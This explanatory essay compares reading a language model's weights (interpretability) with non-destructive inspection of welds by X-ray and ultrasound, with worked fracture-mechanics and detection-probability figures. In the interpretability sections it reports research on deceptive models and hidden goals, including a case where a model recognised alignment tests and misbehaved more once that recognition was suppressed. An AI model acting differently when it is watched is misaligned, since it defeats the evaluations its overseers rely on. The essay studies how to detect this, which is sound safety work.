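# Reading a Neural Network's Weights Compared with Non-Destructive Inspection of Physical Structures

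## The comparison and its terms

Non-destructive testing (NDT) is the inspection of a part for flaws without damaging it, for example by X-ray or ultrasound. Engineers use it on welds, pressure vessels, pipelines and aircraft, where a crack below the surface can grow while the part still works. Developers of artificial intelligence have a similar problem. A language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, may have an unwanted tendency that ordinary use does not reveal, and its developers want to find it before they release the model. One way to look for it is to examine the numbers inside the model, as researchers do in the field of interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defines the field's best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, as the search for explanations of the mechanisms by which a model works.

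The first of the two inspectors in this comparison has a radiograph of a weld, the image that X-rays leave on a film or detector after passing through the steel. She sees the joint from one direction and in two dimensions, and a thin crack at the wrong angle to the beam may leave almost no trace. A dark line means there is less metal along it than around it, and its shape and position suggest a crack or a seam where the metal failed to fuse. Once someone has measured the flaw's depth, usually with ultrasound, an engineer can calculate how close it is to the critical crack size, at which a crack under a given load grows suddenly and the part breaks.

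The second inspector has a file containing every weight of a language model. Weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how a neural network turns inputs into outputs. He can read any weight to its last digit, and he can copy the file, change a number in the copy and watch what happens. But he cannot point to a part of the file and conclude that the model will deceive its users. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei described what such an inspector sees as "vast matrices of billions of numbers" that compute important cognitive tasks in ways that are not obvious. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so this is a developer's account of his own product.

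### How an input passes through a network

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. A neuron, one of its small parts, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive the neuron passes it on, and otherwise it passes on zero. For two inputs the rule is

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs and w₁ and w₂ the weights. (Real networks usually add a constant to the total, and many use a smoother rule than a cut-off at zero.) Let the weights be 0.5 and −1. For the inputs 3 and 1 the total is 1.5 − 1, so the neuron outputs 0.5. For the inputs 1 and 3 the total is 0.5 − 3, which is negative, so the neuron outputs 0. The weights were the same on both occasions. The outputs are activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing one particular input.

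A language model does this on a very large scale. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. In most language models, each layer then carries out two operations. One, called attention, mixes information from earlier tokens into the list at each position. The other passes each list through many neurons of the kind just described. After the last layer, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one.

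Even for the two-weight neuron, whose arithmetic he knows completely, the second inspector does not know what x₁ stands for. He can find out only by tracing it back through the earlier layers, where he has to answer the same question about every other number. This is harder in a real network because most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. Amodei's essay calls this superposition and explains that models mix concepts because this lets them express more concepts than they have neurons.

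The example also shows a limit of "full access". This neuron outputs zero whenever x₂ is at least half of x₁. An inspector who ran only such inputs would record zero every time and might well conclude that the neuron does nothing. Activations exist only for inputs that somebody has run, whereas the same weights apply to every possible input. If a model misbehaves only under one rare condition, the cause is in its weights all along, but the recorded activations may show no sign of it.

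Training adjusts a language model's weights in small steps until the outputs come closer to what the developers reward, so nobody chooses the weights one by one. Amodei repeats a saying of Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and an early researcher in the field, that such systems are grown more than they are built. An inspector can compare a weld with the drawing the welder worked from, but no such drawing exists for the inside of a language model.

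### Access and theory

White-box access lets an investigator read and change a model's weights and activations, while black-box access is limited to its inputs and outputs. A black-box investigator can question the model or place it in a situation designed to elicit misbehavior, but has to judge it from its replies. Developers have white-box access to their own models. Most outsiders have only black-box access, though some arrangements fall in between.

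A hidden defect, loosely, is a property that an object already has when the inspector examines it, that ordinary use does not reveal, and that could cause harm under conditions the object may later meet. In a weld, it is typically a crack or a gap in the fusion. In a model, it is a hidden behaviour, meaning an unwanted tendency that ordinary use and direct questions do not reveal. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) argues that such problems could arise in training and go unnoticed in testing or small-scale use, because models are known to behave differently in different circumstances. The definition is loose because a crack has a length and a location, and it is far from clear that a tendency to deceive has either.

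The inspectors differ in access and theory. Access is how much of the object's state an inspector can observe. Theory is the tested knowledge she uses to judge from an observation whether the object will fail. It has to cover both what a signal means and which flaws are dangerous. Combining two levels of access with two levels of theory gives four cases. This classification was made for this comparison and does not come from a published source.

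| | Strong theory | Weak theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Full access** | Neither field has this | Weights and activations of a language model |
| **Partial access** | Radiograph of a weld | Black-box testing of a language model |

Engineers can examine most of a weld's interior by sawing it into slices, but this destroys the weld. Reading a neural network's weights leaves the network intact, and an investigator can experiment on as many copies as they can afford to run. The investigator therefore has better access to the network than a weld inspector has to a weld that must remain usable.

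The two quantities combine roughly as a product:

P(find) = P(evidence reaches the inspector) × P(inspector recognises it, given that it reaches her)

The first factor depends on access and the second on theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radiograph records 60% of the cracks in some class of weld and the radiographer recognises 90% of those, so she finds 54% of all the cracks. Reading the weights raises the first factor to 100%, at least for faults in the model rather than in the software around it. The investigator of the model then finds a larger share of defects than the radiographer only if he recognises more than 54% of them. The formula leaves out false calls, which are reports of a defect where there is none. An investigator who flagged every unfamiliar pattern in the weights would miss no defects but would make so many false calls that his report would be useless.

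A weld and a neural network are different objects, and inspectors also have different access to them and different theory about them, so any difference in results could have several causes. A fairer test of the value of access would have two teams study the same model, one with its internals and the other with only its inputs and outputs, and compare how much each finds.

### What researchers expect from reading models

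Amodei's essay of April 2025 has become the standard statement of the optimistic view. He wrote that Anthropic and the wider field had spent years trying to create the analogue of a precise MRI scan for AI models. The scan would have a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model again after each attempt to fix it, as doctors scan a patient again after treatment. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years, and he set Anthropic the goal of using it to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He thought it was too early to require such scans by law because it was unclear what companies should be required to do.

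The medical comparison is a little misleading about where the difficulty lies. An MRI scanner, which belongs beside the radiograph in the table above, gives a doctor partial access to a body, and she interprets the scan using well-tested anatomy and pathology. Developers already have better access to a model than any scanner could give, and Amodei hopes for an equivalent of the anatomy. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features, patterns of activity that correspond to concepts a person can understand, in the mid-sized model Claude 3 Sonnet. He thought that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the researchers had catalogued about 3% of the concepts at most, despite having access to all the weights. The billion is a guess, though, and researchers with a catalogue of concepts would still have to work out which combinations are dangerous.

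Amodei argues for looking inside a model rather than questioning it because the investigator is trying to find deceit, and outward behaviour is poor evidence about deceit. He compared questioning the model to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Weld inspection has no equivalent problem, because although the geometry of the steel may hide a crack, its echo does not change to mislead the inspector.

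In 2026 Amodei shifted his emphasis to the time that such work needs. In September, he warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI systems which help to build their successors could outrun developers' ability to understand and control them. He argued that an extra year or two, if spent on alignment (making models pursue what their developers intend), could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. Two months later, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it". The same sentence gives equal place to careful training and to the developer's willingness to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

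The best-known dissent came from Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In May 2025 he published a post in a personal capacity, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). He expects that current research paradigms will not produce a highly reliable way to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". He still wants the research to continue as one of several defences.

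Nanda disputes an argument he used to accept, that examiners must look at a model's internals because a sufficiently capable deceptive model can say whatever they want to hear, while faking its internal processes seems much harder. He still agrees that such a model could deceive examiners through its outputs, but he thinks it is a mistake to hold outward tests to a strict standard without holding interpretability to the same one. Superposition makes internals hard to interpret, and the available tools describe a model's activations only approximately. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* also names several ways to strengthen black-box methods, such as reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, or putting questions to many copies that cannot coordinate and looking for inconsistencies. Nanda even counts retraining a model to be more forthcoming as a black-box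 method, because the investigator learns from the outputs. Retraining changes the weights, so his definition differs slightly from the one given above.

Readers of the post also discussed the problem of proving a negative: how much of a model an investigator must understand before finding no mechanism for deception counts as evidence that there is none. One commenter answered that someone who understands 99.9% of a model can run only that part, leaving out the rest and anything hidden in it. An engineer cannot do this with the unseen part of a weld. The reply was that today's tools do not provide understanding in so strict a sense, since an approximate reconstruction of a model's activations can carry unwanted content.

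Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Nanda first presented his post as a refutation of the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, then added a correction saying that Amodei had not explicitly claimed this. They also use different standards. Amodei's goal for 2027 is to detect most problems. Nanda, who is considering systems far more capable than people, tentatively suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. Engineers often describe an inspection by its a90/95, the flaw size at which a detection probability of at least 90% has been shown with 95% confidence. They can accept 90% partly because they can use fracture theory to predict how long a missed crack will take to become dangerous, and so when to inspect again. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a missed tendency in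 a model develops, which is some reason to want the higher figure. Amodei and Nanda mainly disagree about how far the theory will advance, and Nanda says he is not very confident in his own forecast. He is especially unsure what large numbers of automated researchers might achieve.

Around the beginning of December 2025, Nanda's team based a research programme on this scepticism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team had found the progress of such work, including its own, disappointing, and near-complete understanding still seemed far out of reach. It now measures its methods on proxy tasks, which have checkable results and stand in for the real goal. One such task is to discover the hidden goal of a model organism, a model trained to have a known hidden behaviour so that researchers can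 test detection methods on it.

The team argues that partial understanding can be enough. Its main example is Anthropic's examination of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a 0% misbehaviour rate on the company's existing alignment tests. The model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition by altering the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Their understanding of the model's internals was very incomplete, and the method that worked best was simple and derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same days, Nanda (2025) used this case to argue for simple methods tied to concrete safety goals.

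The team also acknowledged a problem with its own earlier work. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more readable components, and had judged them largely by how accurately the components could reproduce the original activations. It later realized that nobody could say how small the error needed to be, or what a given error implied about how useful the tool was. A maker of X-ray film would be in much the same position if it measured the film's sharpness but never checked how many cracks inspectors found with it.

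*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to this compromise because pragmatic work requires the extra work of interpretability but is judged on the same results as black-box methods, which skip it. Researchers then keep whatever scores well, whether or not it produced any understanding. The critique argues that they would do better to commit to either understanding or results. NDT practice partly supports the DeepMind team, since inspectors trust a technique largely because it has found known flaws in test pieces. But inspectors use fracture theory to decide which flaws to put in the test pieces, and the team has no comparable theory for choosing its proxy tasks.

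## How engineers find a flaw in steel and judge its danger

Weld inspectors rely on wave physics to predict how X-rays or sound will respond to a flaw of a given shape and position, and on fracture mechanics to predict how a crack will behave under load. Engineers can test both theories on pieces of steel they are free to cut open or break.

Welding flaws are either volumetric or planar. A volumetric flaw has thickness in every direction. Examples are porosity, or trapped gas bubbles, and slag, the residue of the flux that protects the molten metal. A planar flaw is a gap with almost no thickness, such as a crack or a lack of fusion, where the weld metal did not bond to the steel beside it. Planar flaws are usually more dangerous because stress concentrates at their sharp edges.

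### A radiograph, step by step

To radiograph a pipe weld, a technician places an X-ray source on one side of the wall and film or a digital plate on the other. The steel absorbs some of the X-rays and scatters others out of the beam. More X-rays get through where there is less steel, so the film is darker there.

The National Bureau of Standards' *Photon Cross Sections, Attenuation Coefficients, and Energy Absorption Coefficients* (1969) derives the law for a narrow beam. Each thin layer of material removes the same fraction of the X-rays that reach it, and adding up the layers gives

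I = I₀ e^(−μx)

where I₀ is the intensity of the beam going in, I is the intensity coming out and x is the thickness of the material. The attenuation coefficient μ is the probability, per unit of path, that an X-ray photon interacts with the material. It depends on the material and on the energy of the photon. For photons of 200 keV (kiloelectronvolts), μ in iron is about 1.09 per centimetre, and carbon steel is close enough to pure iron to use the same figure. Every 6.4 mm of steel then halves the beam, and a wall 26 mm thick lets 5.9% of it through.

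Suppose this wall contains a tight crack, 5 mm deep, whose faces are 0.05 mm apart. If the crack lies along the beam, the X-rays that travel down it cross only 21 mm of steel, and 10.1% of them get through, which is 72% more than on either side of the crack. If the same crack lies across the beam, the X-rays cross only 0.05 mm less steel, and about half a percent more of them get through.

| Position of the crack | Steel missing from the X-rays' path | Extra X-rays behind the crack |
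|---|---|---|
| Along the beam | 5 mm | 72% |
| Tilted 10° from the beam | 0.29 mm | 3% |
| Across the beam | 0.05 mm | 0.5% |

These figures assume ideal conditions. The line behind the first crack is only 0.05 mm wide, and if blur spreads it over 0.3 mm, the difference falls to about 12%. Scattered X-rays, which the narrow-beam law doesn't include, also reach the film and lower the contrast. An inspector could still expect to see the crack that lies along the beam, but a tilt of only ten degrees removes most of the signal, because the same small amount of missing steel is then spread over a band almost 1 mm wide.

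Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describes the same effect in *Applying Ultrasonic Testing in Lieu of Radiography for Volumetric Examination* (2015), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A small misalignment between the X-ray beam and a crack can push the crack's signal below the image noise, and cracks in welds rarely lie parallel to the beam. Volumetric flaws such as gas pores don't depend on alignment in this way. A pore 2 mm across removes 2 mm of steel from the beam's path in any direction, so about 24% more X-rays get through.

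A higher X-ray energy allows a shorter exposure but makes cracks stand out less. At 500 keV, μ in iron is about 0.655 per centimetre, so 18% of the beam passes through the 26 mm wall. The crack that lies along the beam then adds only 39% to the intensity behind it, compared with 72% at the lower energy.

A radiographer can check the sensitivity of each image by laying a penetrameter, a small metal plate with holes in it, on the pipe before the exposure. For a wall between about 25 and 32 mm thick, the construction code used in the NRC study requires a hole 1.27 mm wide to be visible. The plate's thickness is half the hole's width, so at 200 keV about 7% more X-rays pass through the hole than through the metal around it. If the hole is visible, the image has recorded that difference. The radiographer still can't conclude that a tilted crack with a 3% difference would be visible, so she has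 to judge that from the geometry.

### An ultrasonic inspection, step by step

An ultrasonic probe contains a piezoelectric element, which vibrates when a voltage drives it and produces a voltage when an echo shakes it. The inspector couples the probe to the steel with water or gel, since a layer of air would block the sound, and sends in a short pulse. The pulse travels on until it meets a change in acoustic impedance, which is the density of a material multiplied by the speed of sound in it. If the pulse meets the boundary head-on, the amplitude of the echo as a fraction of the incoming amplitude is

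R = (Z₂ − Z₁) / (Z₂ + Z₁)

where Z₁ is the impedance of the first material and Z₂ that of the second. The impedance of air is so much lower than that of steel that R is very close to −1. Almost all of the sound comes back (the minus sign means that the wave returns inverted). A crack 0.05 mm wide, which removes hardly any steel from the path of an X-ray, can therefore return a strong echo. The echo is weaker if the faces of the crack press together or if liquid fills the gap, because more of the sound then crosses it.

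The inspector works out where the echo came from by timing it. The pulse travels to the reflector and back, so

distance = speed × time / 2

The NRC study used shear waves, in which the metal moves at right angles to the wave's direction of travel, and took their speed in carbon steel as 3,230 metres per second. An echo that arrives 20 microseconds after the pulse entered the steel comes from 32 mm away. If the beam travels at 60° to a line perpendicular to the surface, the reflector is 28 mm ahead of where the sound entered and 16 mm below the surface, a depth that a single radiograph cannot give.

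The sound's wavelength is its speed divided by its frequency. At 5 MHz, or five million vibrations per second, it is 3,230 / 5,000,000 metres, which is 0.65 mm. Metal consists of small crystals called grains, and sound scatters from the boundaries between them unless the grains are much smaller than the wavelength. Grains in ordinary carbon steel measure a few thousandths of a millimetre, so they barely disturb a 5 MHz pulse. In coarse-grained metal, echoes from the grains can hide the echo from a flaw.

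Orientation matters as much as it does for X-rays, but a flat crack returns the most sound when it is perpendicular to the beam rather than parallel to it. If the crack tilts by 10°, the reflection leaves at 20° to the incoming beam, and after 32 mm it has drifted about 12 mm to the side, where the probe may miss it. A crack that grows straight out of the inner surface of a pipe is easier to find, because the crack and the surface form a corner that sends sound back the way it came. Rounded flaws such as pores scatter sound in many directions and return less of it.

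Phased-array ultrasound partly solves the problem of aiming the beam. A conventional probe sends sound in only one direction during a scan. A phased-array probe has a row of small elements, and a computer fires them with slightly different delays so that their waves combine into a beam at a chosen angle and depth. An inspector can change the delays to sweep the beam through a range of angles (45 to 75 degrees in part of the NRC study) without moving the probe.

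Many echoes come from the shape of the joint. The weld root reflects sound, and so does a step machined inside the pipe. An inspector can recognise these echoes because they keep the same position along the length of the weld and match an edge on the drawing. The weld crown, a ridge of surplus metal on the outside, keeps the probe off the weld. To examine the metal under it, the inspector may have to bounce the sound off the inner wall, where a phased-array probe can no longer focus it properly. Of the flaws that the NRC study detected with ultrasound, about 46% were found from only one side of the weld. According to the study, this should not be treated as a general rate because few weld types were covered, but an inspector who can reach only one side has to allow for missed flaws.

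Inspectors also narrow the search by using what they know about how pipes fail. In nuclear plants, most cracks that form in service start at the pipe's inner surface, so the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code requires inspectors at operating plants to examine the inner third of the weld and 6.4 mm of steel on either side. Welding can leave flaws at any depth, so inspectors examine the full thickness after a repair.

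### Both methods on the same welds

The NRC study tried both methods on four carbon steel pipes with walls 19 to 28 mm thick and built-in flaws of known type and position. Phased-array ultrasound missed one of the 34 built-in flaws examined, a patch of porosity 5.3 mm long. Radiography missed 5 of the 24 planar flaws. These five were 5.7 to 21.1 mm long, and most were lack-of-fusion flaws.

The laboratory gave radiography good conditions by placing the film or plate inside the pipe, so that the X-rays crossed only one wall. Radiographers in the field often have to shoot through both. Radiography's misses in the study therefore probably come from the physics rather than from poor technique. In one case, a lack of fusion was directly above a hollow in the root of the weld. The radiograph merged the two into a single image, while ultrasound separated them by depth. Earlier comparisons that the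 study reviews also found ultrasound better for planar flaws, and radiography at least as good for volumetric ones.

The analysts who read the ultrasonic data used the manufacturers' drawings to tell the built-in flaws from others nearby. The experiment is therefore good evidence that signals from the built-in flaws reached the instruments, but much weaker evidence of how many flaws an inspector would recognise without drawings. The chance of finding a defect depends on both. Echoes from planar flaws averaged nearly 30 times the amplitude of the background noise, and those from volumetric flaws about 13 times. A common rule of thumb requires only twice the noise.

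The pipes also contained unintended flaws. Inspectors found 90 of these: 20 with both methods, 38 with radiography alone and 32 with ultrasound alone. Either method by itself would have found fewer than two-thirds of them. Much of the difference comes from size, because 31 of the 38 flaws that ultrasound missed were under 4 mm, smaller than the focal spot of its beam. ASME's construction rules would have accepted all 31. The 32 that radiography missed are less certain. The team assumed they were lacks of fusion, a type that radiography typically misses, but some may have been false calls.

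Classifying a flaw proved harder than detecting it. Three analysts used a written decision procedure to classify ultrasonic indications (signals that may come from a flaw) as planar or volumetric. They agreed poorly when weld crowns restricted the scan. Their results were much better on welds whose crowns had been ground flat, but the study still concluded that the classification depended heavily on the analyst. The distinction matters in practice because some acceptance rules treat the two types differently.

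### From an indication to a verdict

ASME's code uses two kinds of acceptance criteria. For new welds, it applies workmanship standards based mainly on the type and length of the flaw. These standards leave out the flaw's depth through the wall, even though depth largely determines whether a crack will break the pipe. For flaws found by inspections before and during service, the code uses criteria based on fracture mechanics to judge whether the part is fit to use. The NRC study warns that fitness criteria alone could let badly made welds pass, but it also questions whether inspectors should apply workmanship rules that require them to identify the type of flaw, because that judgment is so subjective.

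Fracture mechanics begins with the stress around a crack. A crack cannot carry load across its faces, so the load crowds around its tip. In an idealised elastic material the stress ahead of the tip is approximately K/√(2πr), where r is the distance from the tip, and it grows without limit as r approaches zero. The peak stress is therefore useless for comparing cracks. Engineers compare them by K, the stress intensity factor, which sets the scale of the whole stress field near the tip:

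K = Yσ√(πa)

Here σ is the stress the part would carry without a crack, and a is the depth of a crack that starts at a surface. Y is a number that depends on the shape of the crack and the part. For a shallow crack along the edge of a wide plate, Y is about 1.12.

A crack grows suddenly when K reaches the fracture toughness of the material, K_IC. Laboratories measure this property by loading specimens that already contain a crack until they break. Setting K equal to K_IC and solving for a gives the critical crack size:

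a_c = (1/π) × (K_IC / (Yσ))²

For example, a thick steel part might have a toughness of 100 MPa√m and be under a stress of 200 MPa, with Y = 1.12. Dividing the toughness by Yσ, which is 224 MPa, gives 0.446 √m. Squaring this and dividing by π gives a critical crack depth of about 0.063 metres, or 63 mm. For a crack 5 mm deep, K is 28 MPa√m, just over a quarter of the toughness, so the engineer can conclude that this crack will not break the part under this load.

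A crack's danger depends on the stress and the steel's toughness as well as the crack's size. If the stress doubles, the critical size falls to a quarter, about 16 mm. If the stress stays at 200 MPa but the steel is more brittle, with a toughness of 40 MPa√m, the critical size is only 10 mm. The 5 mm crack might return much the same ultrasonic echo in each of these parts, so the engineer has to get the stress from the design and the toughness from material tests. In a weld, she also has to estimate the stresses that remain after the metal cools.

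K depends on the square root of the crack depth a, so a depth estimate that is 20% too low makes K only about 11% too low. The simple formula assumes that the metal deforms permanently only in a small zone at the crack tip. Tough steel in a thin wall often violates that assumption, and engineers then use extended versions of the theory. Y also rises as a crack gets deeper relative to the wall thickness. A crack 63 mm deep cannot fit in the 26 mm pipe wall discussed earlier, so the engineer has to calculate whether the pipe would leak before it broke.

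### When to look again

A crack that is safe today may grow. Each time the load rises and falls, the tip opens and closes and the crack can advance by a tiny amount, a process called fatigue. Over a wide middle range, measurements on metals fit a simple rule known as the Paris law:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

The left side is the growth per load cycle, and ΔK is the difference between the highest and lowest K in the cycle. Engineers find C and m by experiment. For many steels m is about 3, and 7 × 10⁻¹² is a realistic value of C if lengths are in metres and stresses in MPa.

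Suppose that the load on the thick part above cycles between zero and 200 MPa. The 5 mm crack then advances about 0.00015 mm per cycle. As it gets deeper, ΔK rises and the growth speeds up. For m = 3 and a constant Y, adding up the growth from a starting size a₁ gives the number of cycles to the critical size:

N = 2 / (C(YΔσ√π)³) × (1/√a₁ − 1/√a_c)

where Δσ is the range of the stress. The crack takes about 46,000 cycles to grow from 5 mm to 63 mm. It spends 19,000 of them on the first 5 mm of growth and fewer than 5,000 on the last 23 mm. An engineer who waited until the crack was obviously large would have little time left.

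Damage tolerance is the practice of designing and inspecting a part on the assumption that it contains cracks. US Air Force inspectors must reinspect a part within half the calculated time that a crack would take to grow from the smallest detectable size to the critical size. *In-Service Inspection Crack Size Assumptions for Metallic Structures* (2018), a bulletin from the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, cites this rule. The first inspection follows a similar rule, but the calculation starts from the largest crack that the part is likely to have had when new.

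"Smallest detectable" needs care here, because inspectors sometimes find very small cracks by luck. AFGROW's *NDI Capability Evaluation for Cracks*, a section of a handbook on damage-tolerant design, explains that the analysis depends on the largest crack an inspection might miss. The Air Force bulletin uses the a90/95 for this purpose. With the steel part above, the rule gives these intervals:

| Smallest reliably detectable crack | Cycles until it reaches 63 mm | Longest interval between inspections |
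|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mm | 73,000 | 37,000 cycles |
| 5 mm | 46,000 | 23,000 cycles |
| 10 mm | 28,000 | 14,000 cycles |

If an inspection just misses a 5 mm crack, the crack will be about 12 mm deep when the inspector returns 23,000 cycles later. It should then be easier to find, and half of its life remains. Halving the detectable size from 5 to 2.5 mm would lengthen the inspection interval by more than half, while doubling the critical size with a tougher steel would add only about 11%, because large cracks grow so fast.

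An inspection that finds nothing does not prove that a part has no cracks, and damage tolerance does not require such proof. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* explains that the engineer assumes the part has a flaw of the reliably detectable size, even when the test finds none. She then calculates how long the part would survive with it. Readers of Nanda's post raised the problem of proving a negative about models. The engineer can avoid this problem because she has a limit on the size of any flaw she may have missed and a growth law to apply to it.

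The limit can be wrong. When an Air Force inspection misses a fatigue crack of significant size, AFLCMC requires an investigation into the cause. The findings inform later revisions of the assumed crack sizes, so engineers draw on records of failed inspections as well as the theory of how cracks grow.

### Where the theory is weak

For fatigue cracks in carbon steel, theory helps an engineer decide what to look for, how dangerous a crack is and when to inspect again. The theory can fail for one of these decisions and still work for the others.

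Flaws are hard to find in cast stainless steel. Its grains can be several millimetres across, larger than the 0.65 mm wavelength of a 5 MHz shear wave, so they scatter the pulse and fill the signal with echoes. An inspector can lower the frequency to 0.5 MHz, which lengthens the wavelength to about 6.5 mm, but can then no longer resolve small flaws. Sound also travels through a grain at different speeds in different directions, so the beam may bend and an echo can appear to come from the wrong place. The fracture formula still applies to a crack in such a casting, but the engineer may not have a reliable crack depth to put into it. The NRC study covered only fine-grained carbon steel and warns against extending its results to other materials.

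Stress corrosion cracking mainly makes it harder to predict how fast a crack will grow. These cracks grow when tensile stress and a corrosive environment act together, even under a steady load, so engineers cannot predict their growth by counting load cycles. The rate depends on the water chemistry, the temperature and the condition of the metal, and it can vary widely between parts that look alike. The cracks also often branch, which makes their echoes harder to interpret. The NRC study lists them with fatigue cracks as the most common damage in US nuclear plants. AFLCMC's crack sizes apply only to fatigue, and engineers must justify other values for damage such as corrosion.

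An engineer who finds a stress corrosion crack can still use K to judge whether it will break the part today, but setting the next inspection date is harder. If the plausible growth rates differ by a factor of ten, the same crack might become critical in 20 years or in two, and the half-life rule gives an interval of ten years or one. Unless she can narrow that range, she has to plan for the faster rate or replace the part.

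## How often physical inspections miss flaws

To decide when to inspect a part again, an engineer has to know how large a crack the last inspection could have missed. She can't calculate this from wave physics alone. The physics predicts the echo from a crack of known shape and position, but cracks of the same size differ, and so do inspectors. Engineers therefore give inspectors test pieces with known flaws and count how many they find. From the 1970s onwards, such trials showed that trained inspectors using well-understood methods often missed flaws large enough to matter.

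### Making a POD curve

The probability of detection (POD) is the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size. Engineers usually measure it by following the US Department of Defense's handbook, *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009). *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026) cites the handbook as the most prominent standard for such work.

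The trial uses test pieces that match the real part in material, shape and surface finish, with flaws like those that occur in service. Most of the flaws should be of a size that inspectors only sometimes find, because a flaw that everyone finds adds little information. The organisers choose inspectors at random from the people who would do the real work, because testing only the best inspector would overstate what the others can do. The inspectors follow their normal procedure without knowing where the flaws are.

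The organisers can record only whether the inspector reported each flaw (hit/miss data) or, if the instrument gives a measurable signal, the strength of that signal. The handbook recommends at least 60 flaws for hit/miss data, but 40 may be enough for signal strength, because each flaw then provides more information. However, signal strength leaves out the inspector's judgement. In noisy welds, inspectors recognise a flaw partly by the pattern of its echoes, so the strength of one echo doesn't determine whether they will report it. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019) used hit/miss data for this reason.

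A statistician then fits a curve to the results. For hit/miss data, a common choice is

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁a))

where a is the size of the flaw, and b₀ and b₁ are the numbers that make the observed hits and misses most probable. The curve rises from low values for small flaws towards 100% for large ones.

The NRC's Program for the Inspection of Nickel Alloy Components (PINC) tested inspection teams on dissimilar metal welds, which join carbon steel to stainless steel with a nickel alloy. *Results of the Program for the Inspection of Nickel Alloy Components* (Cumblidge, Doctor and colleagues, 2010) gives the probability of detection (POD) for conventional ultrasound as 36% for flaws 5 mm deep, 51% at 10 mm and 67% at 15 mm. A logistic curve with b₀ = −1.21 and b₁ = 0.127 per millimetre matches these figures to within a percentage point. The curve reaches 50% at about 9.5 mm and 90%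 only at about 27 mm, in pipe walls 41 to 47 mm thick.

The flaw size at which the curve reaches 90% is called a90. It is an estimate, since a different set of flaws or inspectors would have given a slightly different curve. The upper 95% confidence bound on this estimate is called a90/95, and it is much larger than a90 if the trial had few flaws. AFGROW's *NDI Methods Summary* points out that the curve does not reach 100% at any practical flaw size.

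A probability-of-detection curve for crack size averages over everything else that affects detection, such as the crack's angle and the inspector's skill. The average applies to real inspections only if these factors vary in the trial as they do in the field. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) notes that this is not always the case.

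### Twenty-nine hits without a miss

An engineer who cares about only one crack size can use a simpler test that needs no curve. She gives the inspector n separate cracks of that size and counts how many the inspector finds. If the inspector's true detection rate is 90%, the chance of finding all n is 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.052 for 28 cracks and 0.047 for 29. An inspector with a true rate of 90% or less would therefore find all 29 less than 5% of the time. If an inspector finds all 29, the engineer can claim a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence.

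If the inspector misses one crack, the number of cracks needed rises to 46, because an inspector with a 90% rate would find at least 45 of 46 about 4.8% of the time. Good inspectors also often fail the test. Someone who finds 95% of such cracks in the long run has only a 23% chance of finding 29 in a row, and someone who finds 99% has about a 75% chance.

AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability* reports that NASA uses the fixed-size approach to qualify its vendors' inspections, while the US Air Force prefers to estimate the whole curve. In the 1970s, engineers considered testing many sizes separately this way but abandoned the idea because it needed too many cracked specimens.

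*A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) traces the choice of 90% and 95% to an arbitrary compromise between caution and the practical limits of testing. To show a 99% detection rate with 95% confidence, an inspector would have to find 299 cracks without a miss. For a 99.9% rate, the number rises to 2,995. Nanda tentatively suggested 99.9% as a standard for stopping catastrophic outcomes. That figure covers a whole set of defences rather than a single inspection, but direct testing would need about as many independent trials to support it.

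### Why hits need false calls

An inspector could pass the 29-crack test by reporting a crack everywhere. The test pieces must therefore include sound metal, and the organisers must count false calls there. The Department of Defense recommends at least three times as many unflawed sites as flawed ones, and at least 100 unflawed sites if the false call rate has to be below 1%. Even an inspector who made no false calls at 100 sites would have shown only that the rate was below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

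Any inspection that uses a signal threshold can trade misses for false calls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cracks of a certain size return echoes with an average strength of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, while echoes from sound metal average 2 with the same spread. A part has 10 such cracks and 1,000 sound places:

| Reporting threshold | Cracks found, on average | False calls, on average |
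|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 9.8 | 23 |

The lower threshold raises the probability of detection (POD) from 84% to 98%, but it also makes most of the inspector's reports false alarms. If each report means cutting open a weld, the owner may reasonably prefer the higher threshold. At a low enough threshold, the inspector reports a flaw everywhere, including where there is none, so the POD is 100% for flaws of every size.

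Something close to this happened in PINC. Six teams used conventional ultrasound to look for flaws from the outside of the same pipes:

| Team number | POD for a flaw 10 mm deep | Chance of a false call in a blank stretch of weld |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 79% | 8% |
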